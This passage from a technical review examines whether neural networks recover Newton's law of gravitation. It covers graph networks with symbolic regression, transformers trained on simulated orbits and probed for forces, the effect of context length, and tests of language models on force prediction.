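| Phoebe (moon of Saturn) | −11.38 | −6.42 | 91,000 |

The failures have a physical explanation. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so its mass can be inferred only from its pull on other bodies. Miranda is about 76,000 times lighter than Venus, but it is so close to Uranus that its pull on the planet is about 1.6 percent of the sun's. Venus has no moon, and even at its closest it pulls on the earth with only about a thirty-thousandth of the sun's force. A network with typical errors of 4 percent is unlikely to detect that. The method is only part of the problem, since no analysis can determine the mass of a body that has no measurable effect on anything else.

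In the 2022 paper, Lemos and colleagues replaced the edge function with the formula PySR had found and fitted the masses and $G$ again. They report that the mean error in the masses fell from 9.1 percent to 1.6 percent. These percentages almost certainly refer to the logarithms of the masses. In the workshop table, the logarithms are off by about 10 percent on average, whereas the average error in the masses themselves would be hundreds of thousands of percent because of Phoebe alone. For a body with a hundred-millionth of the sun's mass, a 1.6 percent error in the logarithm means the mass is wrong by about a third.

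The improvement is still large. Once the exact form of the force was fixed, the network's errors no longer obscured small pulls. The remaining errors also fit the physical explanation better. The correlation between the logarithm of a body's gravitational influence on the others and the logarithm of the error in its mass strengthened from −0.64 to −0.87. Orbits computed with the formula and the refitted masses were as accurate as those computed with Newton's law and the correct masses.

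### Removing Newton's laws from the design

In the workshop paper, Lemos and colleagues also tried the model without Newton's second law. Instead of dividing the total force by $v_i$, they let a second network convert it into an acceleration, as in the 2019 design. The model fit the data similarly well, but the learned numbers no longer resembled the masses, and symbolic regression no longer recovered the law of gravitation. Their explanation is that the first network can apply an arbitrary function to the mass and the second can undo it. The paper gives no figures for this experiment, but the experiment is the best evidence that the result depended on the built-in mechanics as well as the data.

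In *Learning physics-consistent particle interactions*, Han, Kammer and Fink (2022) found a similar failure when they tested the workshop method on simulated groups of eight particles with four kinds of force, including springs and electric charges. The workshop method predicted accelerations nearly as well as their own method but got the forces between pairs badly wrong. Their method, which divides by the known mass, had errors two to three orders of magnitude smaller.

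Han and colleagues probably didn't test all of the workshop method, so their result may not refute it. They report that its forces violated Newton's third law. This can't happen in the version that Lemos and colleagues describe, because the model computes one force per pair and reverses the sign to get the other. When Han and colleagues describe the method, they mention only the division by a learned number, so they seem to have left the third law out.

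If so, the failure follows from the equations. Without the third law, one can multiply any $v_i$ and all the forces on body $i$ by ten and get the same accelerations, so the data determine neither the masses nor the forces. Han and colleagues also ran a test on 258 argon atoms of equal mass. They gave every atom the same learned number, which leaves only one common factor undetermined, and the method generally did better.

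*Decomposing heterogeneous dynamical systems with graph neural networks* (2024), by another group, simulated 960 particles that attract one another within a limited distance, with 16 different hidden masses among them. Following Lemos and colleagues, it used PySR on the trained network and recovered both the inverse-square dependence and all 16 masses. The network's long-run predictions were imprecise, so the extracted law was again better than the network.

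### How far the result reaches

Lemos and colleagues made a slightly stronger claim in each version of the paper. In the workshop paper, they called the result a proof of principle that the method can extract unknown laws, and in the 2022 preprint they called it a validation. In the abstract of the 2023 journal version, they wrote that their results "demonstrate that our method can discover unknown laws".

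The method had to find the masses, the gravitational constant and the exponent together, from accelerations that differ enormously in size. The same procedure could in principle return a different exponent, or a force that isn't a power law. It also recovered hidden properties of the bodies, which BACON and Eureqa had done only in simpler settings.

But the network received in advance the framework that made up much of what was new in Newton's theory. *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) cites the study as showing how useful built-in inductive biases are, a more modest conclusion than the one in the study's abstract. Lemos and colleagues write that the rediscovery was possible only because of such biases, particularly Newton's second and third laws and spherical symmetry. They describe their method as a tool for scientists, not a replacement for their knowledge.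 AI-Newton, by contrast, had to find the second law itself, though Fang and colleagues gave it other help.

Quanta Magazine's *Powerful ‘Machine Scientists’ Distill the Laws of Physics From Raw Data* reported that the algorithm "skipped Kepler's laws altogether". It could hardly have found them, because PySR was searching for a formula for the force between two bodies, not a description of whole orbits.

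So the result supports using the method on an unknown force if researchers already have reason to think the force acts between pairs of bodies and obeys Newton's laws of motion. The design can't represent many other forces, such as the magnetic force between two moving charges. That force depends on the charges' velocities, which aren't inputs to the edge function, and it generally violates Newton's third law in the form used here.

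The method had little chance of finding one known deviation from Newton's law in the solar system. Mercury's ellipse turns by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newtonian gravity predicts, and general relativity explains the excess. The HORIZONS positions include this effect, but it changes the sun's pull on Mercury by only about one part in ten million. That is far too small to detect in an edge function with errors of several percent, so a physicist would have to look for it afterwards by comparing the extracted formula with the orbits.

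## A transformer that predicts orbits without Newton's force law

Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravitation from a network that already contained Newton's second and third laws. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a transformer, which has no such structure, arrives at the same law just by learning to predict orbits. They found that it does not, and presented the result at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa stresses that the team asked whether such networks have moved from prediction to laws so far, not whether they ever could.

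### Ten million solar systems

Each of the 10 million training sequences describes one simulated solar system with one to ten planets. The stars have 0.5 to 5 times the sun's mass, and the planets have between a ten-millionth and a thousandth of the sun's mass. A sequence lists the x and y coordinates of every body at intervals of one week in half the sequences and six months in the other half. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate's range, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU), into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. A bin is about 0.014 AU wide, and the earth moves about eight bin widths in a week.

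The transformer had 109 million parameters and trained for 25 passes over 20 billion tokens. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. A high R² is easy to get on this task, because a baseline that guesses a planet hasn't moved since the last observation gets about 0.998. But the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the baseline's, and still about 1,000 times smaller when it predicted 100 steps ahead.

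Nothing in the training data required the network to compute forces. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another and calculated each orbit by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time. Every planet in the data therefore follows a perfect ellipse, which a network can continue without the inverse-square law. Liu makes the general point in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that many models of the world can fit a single task equally well.

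### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues therefore looked at how the network behaves on new tasks. Their method, the inductive bias probe, uses fine-tuning, which means continuing a network's training on a small new dataset.

The probe is easiest to follow when there are only a few possible states and every output is 0 or 1. Suppose an agent starts at position 1 on a line of five positions, and each token moves it right, moves it left or leaves it in place. The sequences "right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both end at position 2. The experimenter randomly assigns 0 or 1 to each position, fine-tunes the network on 100 sequences labelled this way, and collects its answers for other sequences. After repeating this with 100 random assignments, the experimenter computes two scores:

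$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(m_D(x) = m_D(x')\,\big|\,\text{same state}\big),$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(m_D(x) = m_D(x')\,\big|\,\text{different states}\big),$$

where $m_D(x)$ is the answer for sequence $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. R-IB measures whether the network respects the state, and D-IB whether it distinguishes between states. A network that always answers 0 has a perfect R-IB but fails on D-IB. Because the labels are random, even a perfect learner gives two different positions the same answer half the time, so Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores to make 1 perfect and 0 uninformative.

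They applied these scores to lines of two to five positions and to the board game Othello, using five kinds of network trained to predict the next move. The networks nearly always predicted legal moves. They scored well on the shortest lines, but on a line of five positions the transformer's R-IB was 0.48 and its D-IB 0.68, and in Othello they were 0.70 and 0.62. The networks tended to group together different boards that allow the same next moves. This makes sense, since predicting a legal move doesn't require telling them apart. The transformer's D-IB was only 0.46 for pairs of such boards, compared with 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. Training on moves was still useful for new tasks. After the same fine-tuning to judge which colour had more tiles, the transformer trained on moves was right 95.6 percent of the time and an untrained one 75.4 percent.

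In the orbit experiment, the state consists of six numbers: two for the planet's position relative to the star, two for its relative velocity, and the two masses. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets of 100 points each. The label of a point was a weighted sum of its six numbers, with different random weights for each dataset. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each dataset and then measured how similarly the copies treated any two new inputs:

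$$\hat I(x_i, x_j) = -\frac{1}{100}\sum_{D}\big(m_D(x_i) - m_D(x_j)\big)^2.$$

They computed the same quantity for an oracle, a simple model that receives the true six numbers. If the transformer extrapolated from the state, it would give similar answers for two inputs whenever the oracle did. The transformer often differed from the oracle, giving similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

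This is evidence against a bias towards the Newtonian state, but only weak evidence about the force law in particular. A planet's position and velocity, together with the masses, also determine its ellipse, so someone who used only Kepler's laws could work with the same six numbers.

### Fine-tuning on forces

Vafa and colleagues therefore also tested forces directly. They gave the transformer the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system, fine-tuned it on the true force vectors for 1 percent of the observations, and had it predict the rest. Its predictions were poor. An oracle did well by predicting each force as the average of the forces at the two labelled points with the most similar true states.

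They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 systems of one star and one planet. To find out which law it followed, they ran PySR on its predictions, with the true planet mass $m_1$, star mass $m_2$ and distance $r$ as inputs. They did this for five samples, which they call galaxies.

| Sample | Formula fitted to the transformer's forces, up to a constant factor |
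|---|---|
| 1 | $\frac{r}{1+m_2 r}\left(1.45+\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

The same procedure recovered $m_1m_2/r^2$ all five times from the oracle's predictions. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer has not learned a universal law and extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample.

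### Whether the forces could be worked out at all

It isn't clear that this test was fair, because a learner with the right law might still have failed it. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but the mass has almost no effect on its orbit. A planet with a hundred-thousandth of the sun's mass, orbiting a sun-like star at 20 AU, shifts the star by about 0.0002 AU, roughly a seventieth of a bin's width. The planets' masses vary by a factor of 10,000, so two planets can produce practically the same sequence of tokens even when the force on one is thousands of times stronger.

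Vafa and colleagues anticipate this problem. They included the true force at two moments from every test system in the fine-tuning data. The masses don't change during an orbit, so one known force $F_0$ at distance $r_0$ is enough to calculate all the others:

$$F = F_0\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^2.$$

This is only a partial answer. A physicist would have both the known force and the orbit, but the transformer's input at test time contains only positions. It can use the two known forces only if fine-tuning has stored something equivalent to the planet's mass in its weights, separately for each of the 1,000 test systems. A network could have a bias towards the inverse-square law and still fail because it hadn't memorised those values.

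Their other answer was to train a new transformer on 10 million pairs of bodies with comparable masses, between 0.0001 and 0.01 times the sun's. Both bodies then move noticeably around their common centre of mass. Their distances from it give the ratio of the masses, and Kepler's third law gives the sum, so the positions do determine the force. The results were nearly the same. PySR returned $m_1/e^r$, which correctly increases with one of the masses and decreases with distance, but far too steeply at large distances.

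The rerun answers the objection better in principle than in practice, because such light bodies move very slowly. A pair with a combined mass of 0.01 suns, 20 AU apart, takes about 890 years to complete an orbit. Vafa and colleagues say they left the other settings unchanged, so a sequence of 1,000 weekly observations would cover at most 19 years, or 2 percent of the orbit, which would make the masses hard to infer.

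The solar system test is more convincing. It rescales the forces on each planet so that the largest has length 1. The masses then cancel, and the correct answer is an arrow pointing at the sun with length $(r_{\min}/r)^2$, where $r_{\min}$ is the planet's smallest distance from the sun. For the earth, this length stays between 0.93 and 1, so the transformer mostly had to predict the direction of the sun, and it still did badly.

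The strength test also had a problem with scale. With these masses and orbit sizes, the largest forces are about two billion times the smallest. Vafa and colleagues trained on the squared error of the forces, which depends almost entirely on the largest ones. Lemos and colleagues had avoided this problem by putting the forces on a logarithmic scale, but Vafa and colleagues don't mention doing this.

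The oracle control can't settle these doubts because the oracle had much better information. It received the exact masses and velocities, while the transformer had to infer them from positions rounded to bins. The sun's pull changes the earth's weekly displacement by about one bin from one week to the next, and changes Saturn's by about a ninetieth of a bin. The 2026 explanation by Liu and colleagues also involves the bins, along with the long context. Vafa and colleagues also tested only the 5,000 points whose true states were closest to states in the training data, which suits an oracle that looks up its nearest neighbours. The control does show that PySR finds the law when the predicted forces are nearly right. A fairer control would give a conventional orbit-fitting program the same tokens and few known forces, then check whether Newton's formula gives the remaining forces.

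### What the strange formulas mean

The five formulas are weaker evidence than their obvious absurdity suggests. All five samples come from the same fine-tuned transformer, and each consists of 1,000 points drawn at random from the same test set, so the samples differ only by chance. If the transformer's predictions followed five different laws in five different regions, each random sample would mix them together. The formulas more likely differ because no short formula fits the predictions well, and PySR returns whichever poor fit happens to score best on each sample.

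The formulas support this reading. If $m_1$ is in solar masses, as in the simulation, it is never more than 0.001, so $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ is practically the same for every planet and formula 2 is effectively a constant. In formula 3, $0.48/m_1$ ranges from 480 to 4.8 million. For a planet with a hundred-thousandth of the sun's mass, changing the mass by 1 percent takes the sine through about 76 full cycles, so its value is close to random. Formula 4 has the same problem.

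The formulas were strange partly because of PySR's settings. Vafa and colleagues allowed addition, multiplication, inverses, exponentials, sines and cosines, and formulas of up to 20 symbols. Lemos and colleagues had allowed only the four arithmetic operations, so PySR could not have returned nested cosines, however bad the predictions were.

Even so, the transformer's predictions were evidently not close to the true law. That law is short and can be written with the allowed operations, and PySR found it every time in the oracle's predictions. The formulas are evidence that the transformer's predictions were bad, but not that the network contains five alternative laws of gravity.

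### Whether fine-tuning destroys what it measures

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object that a bad result after fine-tuning might be due to the changes fine-tuning makes to the network. They repeated the orbit experiment with a 109-million-parameter transformer and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe, which does not change the network.

| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
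|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

On the solar system, the fully fine-tuned network's force predictions for Jupiter had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true force, so the predicted force was close to a repulsion. Internò and colleagues also found that fine-tuning made speed and distance harder to read from the neurons it had changed most. They conclude that the network had encoded the physics and that the test itself erased this encoding.

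The comparison with the raw positions is good evidence that the network had computed something related to force. The evidence that it had computed the inverse-square law is much weaker. The best formula extracted from the probe was $0.1/r^2$ plus a leftover sine term, chosen from seven candidates. The simplest candidate printed in the paper is $1/(1/r + 1.16)$, which makes gravity stronger with distance. The paper's formula for the fine-tuned network matches formula 1 in the table above, apart from rounding, so it seems to have been taken from Vafa and colleagues.

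Internò and colleagues may also have exaggerated the damage from fine-tuning. They list a learning rate of 0.001, and a higher rate moves the weights further at each step. Vafa and colleagues tried rates only up to 0.0005 and found 0.0002 best for the force vectors. Internò and colleagues partly blame the fine-tuning data, in which they say every star has the same mass. That is true of the solar system test, but the 10,000 systems in the strength test had stars of different masses.

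The two groups also measure different things, since the linear probe only detects information about the force, while the inductive bias probe tests whether the network uses it on a new task. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, argue that a successful linear probe is not a sound basis for inferring that a model uses a conserved quantity, and the same caution applies to forces. The study by Vafa and colleagues therefore supports the claim that this transformer doesn't extrapolate by Newton's law after fine-tuning on a few examples, but it doesn't show that the original network contained no information about forces.

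Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned untrained networks for comparison in their Othello experiments, but they report no such test for the orbits. It is therefore unclear whether learning to predict orbits made the transformer better or worse at predicting forces, or made no difference.

In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) found a similar gap between performance and physics without fine-tuning. They tested agents that learn an internal model of their surroundings and use it to control a pendulum, a pole on a cart or a jointed arm. They compared the internal states each model predicted with the states it computed from what actually happened. Some agents performed the task well even though these predictions were inaccurate after only a few steps. In one type of agent, the researchers removed the parts trained on reward and planned with the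 internal model alone. Performance on the pendulum and the cart then dropped sharply for agents that worked from images.

### Language models and the same test

Newton's law probably appears many times in a language model's training data, so the model has to recognise where the law applies rather than discover it. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test of this with o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the true force at ten of them, and asked it to predict the force at the others. They told the models that the planet was orbiting the sun, but called the forces only "outcomes".

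The task takes one line of arithmetic for someone who spots the pattern. In the published example, the planet is 26.99 AU from the sun at one labelled moment, and the outcome is 0.0000291. At the last moment it is 25.62 AU away, so the inverse-square law gives

$$0.0000291 \times \left(\frac{26.99}{25.62}\right)^2 \approx 0.0000323.$$

Most of the models' predictions were poor. PySR fitted simpler formulas to them than to the transformer's predictions, though Vafa and colleagues think this may be due to differences in the set-up, such as the small number of solar systems.

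These were leading models in mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a rerun with newer ones. The closest later tests use different problems. Panchekha, in *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, gave ChatGPT Pro simulated sky positions of the sun and a planet like Mars, and told it the data came from a "nanocircuit" experiment. After 67 minutes it had tried combinations of circles but had not found the elliptical orbits. This was a single informal trial with a deliberately misleading prompt, so it is weak evidence about what such models can do with an honest one.

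Newer models can write down force laws. In an example from *DiscoverPhysics*, Claude Opus 4.7 ran 16 rounds of experiments in a two-dimensional world and proposed a pull that weakens as $1/r$ instead of $1/r^2$. Getting such laws right is harder. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) tested 12 models in worlds with altered physics and counted a discovery only if the law was correct and the model's own exploration supported it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 16.7 percent of cases and the other 11 models in none. Claude Opus 5 stated the correct law in 16.7 percent of cases, but never with adequate evidence.

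## Why some transformers represent ellipses and others forces

The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained continued orbits accurately but predicted forces badly after fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues trace the failure to how the network received its data. They gave transformers exact coordinates instead of binned ones and varied how many past positions the network could use. The network's activations encoded the shape of the ellipse most precisely when it could use a long history, and the force most precisely when it could use only the last two positions.

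### A blurred map of space

A transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, which starts out random. In the network that Vafa and colleagues trained, each of the 7,000 coordinate bins had its own token, so at the start of training nothing indicated that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501.

Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to predict the true coordinates from the embeddings of the trained network that Vafa and colleagues had released. The R² was about 0.86 for both x and y. Because the bins run from −50 to 50 AU, this still leaves a typical error of about 11 AU, which is more than Saturn's distance from the sun.

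In a smaller experiment on sine waves, they measured how the map depends on the number of bins $V$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\,\frac{V^{1.33}}{D^{1.15}}.$$

With twice as many bins, it therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. Lengthening the embeddings beyond eight numbers hardly helped.

They call the poor map a "deal breaker", since a network that can't work out distances can't compute an inverse-square force. This probably goes too far, because the bins seem to make forces harder to learn without preventing it. The same network predicted the next position very precisely, so its later layers must have recovered precise positions in some form that a linear probe on the embeddings misses. Internò and colleagues could also read forces fairly well from a similar network.

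Exact coordinates avoid the problem, but Vafa and colleagues had tried them and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues explain that a network generating an orbit feeds each prediction back in as input, so small errors build up until the planet falls into the sun or flies off. Bins limit this by restricting each prediction to a fixed set of values. Liu and colleagues instead added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With the best noise level, exact coordinates beat the best choice of bins at every amount of training data. Without noise, exact coordinates could do worse than bins when there was a lot of data, as there was in Vafa and colleagues' study.

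### Two positions or a hundred

Exact coordinates alone did not produce the force law. For this part, Liu and colleagues simulated single planets around a sun fixed at the origin, with $GM = 1$. Each orbit had 100 positions, 0.2 time units apart. Half the length of the ellipse, $a$, ranged from 0.5 to 2, and the eccentricity, which measures how elongated the ellipse is, ranged from 0 to 0.8.

They then searched the networks' layers with linear probes and reported the best score for each quantity. For the force, the targets were its strength and its two components. For the ellipse, they were half its length, half its width, and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points from the sun toward the planet's closest approach and grows with the eccentricity.

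| Positions in context | R² for force | R² for ellipse parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Between these two lengths the scores changed steadily, with longer contexts favouring the ellipse.

The long context also gave better predictions, and noise is a good reason to expect this. Every point on an ellipse with the sun at one focus satisfies

$$|\mathbf r| = p - \mathbf e\cdot\mathbf r,$$

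where $p$ is a constant and $\mathbf e$ is a vector along the long axis. There are three unknown numbers, so three positions determine the ellipse, and a hundred positions average out most of the noise. A network with two positions has nothing to average over.

It isn't clear how far the pattern extends beyond orbits. *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026) reports that attention models make short-term forecasts using information about the whole set of states a system visits, which fits the pattern. In *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026), a transformer with a context of four states matched the period of a simple repeating map in 73.7 percent of cases, and one with a context of 255 states did so in 24.5 percent. But the longer context far exceeded the length of the training sequences, so the paper warns against attributing the drop to long context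 itself.

### Why two positions favour the force

Liu and colleagues argue only that Newton's law is a second-order equation, so the next position depends on the last two. The details show why the force in particular should appear. Expand the position $\mathbf r$ a short time $\Delta t$ forwards and backwards, with velocity $\mathbf v$ and acceleration $\mathbf a$:

$$\mathbf r(t+\Delta t) \approx \mathbf r(t) + \mathbf v\,\Delta t + \tfrac12\mathbf a\,\Delta t^2,$$

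$$\mathbf r(t-\Delta t) \approx \mathbf r(t) - \mathbf v\,\Delta t + \tfrac12\mathbf a\,\Delta t^2.$$

Adding the two removes the velocity. With gravity for the acceleration, this leaves

$$\mathbf r(t+\Delta t) \approx 2\mathbf r(t) - \mathbf r(t-\Delta t) - \frac{GM\,\mathbf r(t)}{|\mathbf r(t)|^3}\,\Delta t^2.$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line and only require adding and subtracting inputs. The last term, the acceleration times a constant, is the only non-linear part. A network that predicts by this formula has to compute the force somewhere.

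The formula works well on a circular orbit of radius 1. If the planet is at (1, 0) and was at (0.9801, −0.1987) one step earlier, moving in a straight line would take it to (1.0199, 0.1987) at the next step. Gravity subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives (0.9799, 0.1987), close to the true position of (0.9801, 0.1987).

The formula also shows that a two-position network is sensitive to noise. Noise of 0.1 per coordinate, the level that worked best in the orbit-generation test, causes an error of about 0.22 in the straight-line part, which is over five times the contribution of gravity in this example.

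A transformer can compute the straight-line part, but not with a single attention head alone. Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* that a single head averages past inputs using positive weights, so it can't add one position and subtract another. When they trained a single-head network on a vibrating mass whose motion required weights of opposite signs, its predictions did not reproduce the natural frequency. Using two heads solved the problem. Ordinary transformers also have a direct path from the latest input to the output that allows opposite signs, but Duthé and colleagues had switched it off to study attention alone.

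The derivation assumes that the planet moves only a little in each step, which isn't true of all the orbits in the data. On the smallest and most elongated ones, the planet passes the sun at a distance of 0.1. Its acceleration there is 100, so the gravity term is 4, although the orbit is only 1 unit long. The last two positions still determine the next one, but this formula no longer holds.

The derivation can't fully explain the score of 0.999. Forces in the data range from about 0.08 to 100, and R² depends mostly on the largest, so much of the score comes from close passes, where the formula fails. Another part of the explanation may be that, with $GM$ fixed, the force depends only on the planet's current position. The network receives that position directly, and many networks that compute rich functions of it might score highly.

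The two-position network had enough information to determine the ellipse as well as the force, even though the ellipse scored lower. When $GM$ and the direction of travel are known, two positions and the time between them determine the whole orbit (finding it is known as Lambert's problem). The difference in scores shows which description was easier to read from the network's activations.

### Whether the short context supplies the answer

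Liu and colleagues limited the context to two positions because Newton's law is second-order, so earlier positions don't matter. This limit builds in the law's second-order form but not the inverse-square law, since it also suits a spring or any other force that depends on position. It builds in less than the design of Lemos and colleagues, which included Newton's second and third laws, but it is close to the assumption that Li and colleagues used to separate a planet's distance from its rate of change.

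Someone who didn't know the law might find the right context length by trial. Duthé and colleagues tested a system of two coupled masses while recording only one of them. Three past positions were too few to predict its motion, but four were enough, which matches the two positions and two velocities in the system's state. For orbits, however, predictions keep improving beyond two positions. Choosing the length by prediction error would therefore favor a long context, which leads the transformer to represent the ellipse.

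The number of positions needed also depends on the sun's mass being fixed. In the data of Vafa and colleagues, the stars' masses vary tenfold, so the same two positions are compatible with a weak or a strong pull. In noiseless data, a third position would determine the strength of the pull, because three positions give the acceleration at the middle one, and multiplying its magnitude by $r^2$ gives $GM$. Noisy or binned data would require many more positions.

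*Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?* (2026) demonstrates the general problem. In each of its test processes, a new value depends on two past values. A network trained on a single process was nearly optimal with a window of two, but a network trained on many processes needed a much longer window to identify which process had produced the data. When the second network also received a separate stretch of earlier data, a recent window of two was enough. The same approach might work for orbits around different stars, where the network could use the earlier stretch to find the star's mass.

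Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, found another way to keep the history. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, in this case black or white, and each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and its number of black neighbours. The rule differs between grids, so the network has to infer it from eight observed frames, and cutting the context would remove the evidence. Guo and Liu instead attached each cell's previous neighbourhood to its token, so that each colour appeared alongside the colours that determined it. The share of unseen rules for which a small transformer predicted the next eight frames perfectly rose from 25.8 to 99.9 percent. Guo and Liu still chose the pairing themselves, but the network could learn a local rule without losing the history needed to identify it.

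### Whether the network uses the force

As with any linear probe, the scores that Liu and colleagues report don't show that the network uses the force. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider built an extreme example. They gave a simulated controller the exact state of a pole on a cart and added errors to its model of how the state changes. A probe still recovered the state perfectly, but the controller's predictions and control got worse.

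A score of about 0.9 may also be less impressive than it looks. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (Bao, 2026) studies a network that learns to predict videos of a pendulum. Bao searched its activations for a quantity that stays constant and compared the result with the energy. The correlation was between 0.967 and 0.975 in three trained networks, but it ranged from 0.17 to 0.91 in six untrained ones. Bao used flexible polynomials instead of linear probes, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they show why an untrained network is a useful control. Liu and colleagues report no such control for force or ellipse parameters, so it is hard to tell whether the long-context network's 0.9 for force reflects anything it learned.

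Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, set a higher standard on a simpler system, a mass on a spring. They trained 25 small transformers to predict its next position $x$ and velocity $v$ from up to 65 earlier states, with a different frequency $\omega$ and time step in each sequence. They compared three numerical methods the networks might use. One, the matrix exponential, gives the exact next state:

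$$\begin{pmatrix} x_{n+1}\\ v_{n+1}\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\cos\omega\Delta t & \tfrac{1}{\omega}\sin\omega\Delta t\\ -\omega\sin\omega\Delta t & \cos\omega\Delta t\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x_{n}\\ v_{n}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The other two approximate this step, one from several earlier states and the other from a series expansion. Each method needs its own intermediate quantity, such as the four numbers in this matrix, and they applied four criteria to it:

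1. A probe can read the quantity from the activations.
2. Networks that encode it better also predict better.
3. The quantity explains most of the variation in some layer's activations.
4. Changing the quantity inside the network changes the output as the method predicts.

They call the first two correlational, the third weak causal evidence and the fourth strong causal evidence.

| Criterion | Multistep | Series expansion | Matrix exponential |
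|---|---|---|---|
| Readable (best R²) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation with performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Variation explained (best R²) | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Networks that pass the intervention | 44% | 44% | 72% |

The intervention replaced a layer's activations with ones computed from the intermediate quantity alone. When this quantity was the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 networks still predicted better than guessing the average. Another intervention changed the time step used to compute the quantity. In the two networks shown, the output followed this change most closely for the matrix exponential.

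Kantamneni and colleagues generated artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone, and probes for the other two methods gave scores close to those from the real activations. A probe can therefore read a quantity fairly well even when it is only a by-product of a different calculation, which matters for the orbit study. The group's own conclusion is less well supported when friction is added, because the matrix exponential then explained at most 16 percent of the variation in any layer, and they report no intervention for that case.

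This study also suggests that a long history doesn't always lead to curve fitting. These networks could use dozens of earlier states, but the evidence suggests they applied a step-by-step rule and inferred its constants from those states. Unlike the orbit networks, they received the velocity directly.

Liu and colleagues met the first criterion for force but reported no intervention. One test would be to double the encoded force for a planet at distance 1, which by the formula above should move the predicted next position 0.04 closer to the sun. If the position didn't move, the force would be readable from the transformer but not used in its prediction.

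### What the two orbit studies leave open

The two studies are compatible, because Liu and colleagues only probed for the force, in networks trained on simpler data. They did not run the inductive bias probe on their two-position network or extract a formula from it, so it is unknown whether that network would predict forces any better on a new task. Liu and colleagues are suitably cautious in their summary for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, writing that the network "begins to infer the underlying gravitational forces".

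It is also unclear which of the later study's changes mattered most for the original failure. The study replaced the bins, shortened the context, fixed the sun's mass and used a single time step, but it didn't retrain the original network with each change alone and repeat the force test.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, come closer to such a test. They kept the 7,000 bins and a context of 999 tokens, and varied the masses. In one version, the network predicted the planet's movement relative to its star and was also trained to predict how its representation of each body would change. After fine-tuning on 25 known forces per orbit, the average cosine between the predicted and true force directions was 0.544, compared with 0.337 for the plain network. On orbits around stars of twice the mass, without further fine-tuning, it was 0.413, compared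 with 0.271 for the plain network.

So a network can get better at forces without a short context or exact coordinates, but the result is still far from a force law. A cosine of 0.544 corresponds to an angle of 57 degrees, when every arrow should point straight at the star, and each network was trained only once. The best forecasts of ordinary orbits came from a different version, which calculated distances between bodies, so better forces didn't mean better forecasts.

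### Whether learning Kepler's description is a failure

The long-context network did more than memorize its training data. It predicted orbits it had not seen, and its activations encoded each orbit's size, shape and orientation almost perfectly. These quantities are conserved for a planet around a fixed sun, so they are as much a part of the physics as the force is. This makes it unfair for Liu and colleagues to equate fitting curves with "effectively memorizing the training distribution" when they describe the choice of context as deciding whether a network becomes "a curve-fitter or a physicist".

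As in the original study, nothing in the data favoured forces, and here the ellipse also gave better predictions. Other researchers count the same kind of result as a success. BACON's best-known achievement was Kepler's third law, and *JEPA-Anything* (2026) presents the law as evidence that its network learned something physical. There, the frequencies in the network's activations fell with orbit size with an exponent of −1.4991, where Kepler's law gives −1.5. (A network that predicts orbits well has to get their periods right, so this is a fairly easy test.)

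*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) defends a middle position. Freeborn fitted two models to Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. One drew smooth curves through the planet's position in the sky over time. The other had an elliptical orbit built in and found an eccentricity of 0.096 and a period of 687.05 days, close to the modern values of 0.093 and 687. Freeborn argues that the second model has a genuine understanding of the orbit's structure if the built-in assumptions are right. Newton's laws still rank higher in this account because they explain both planets and cannonballs with the same few principles.

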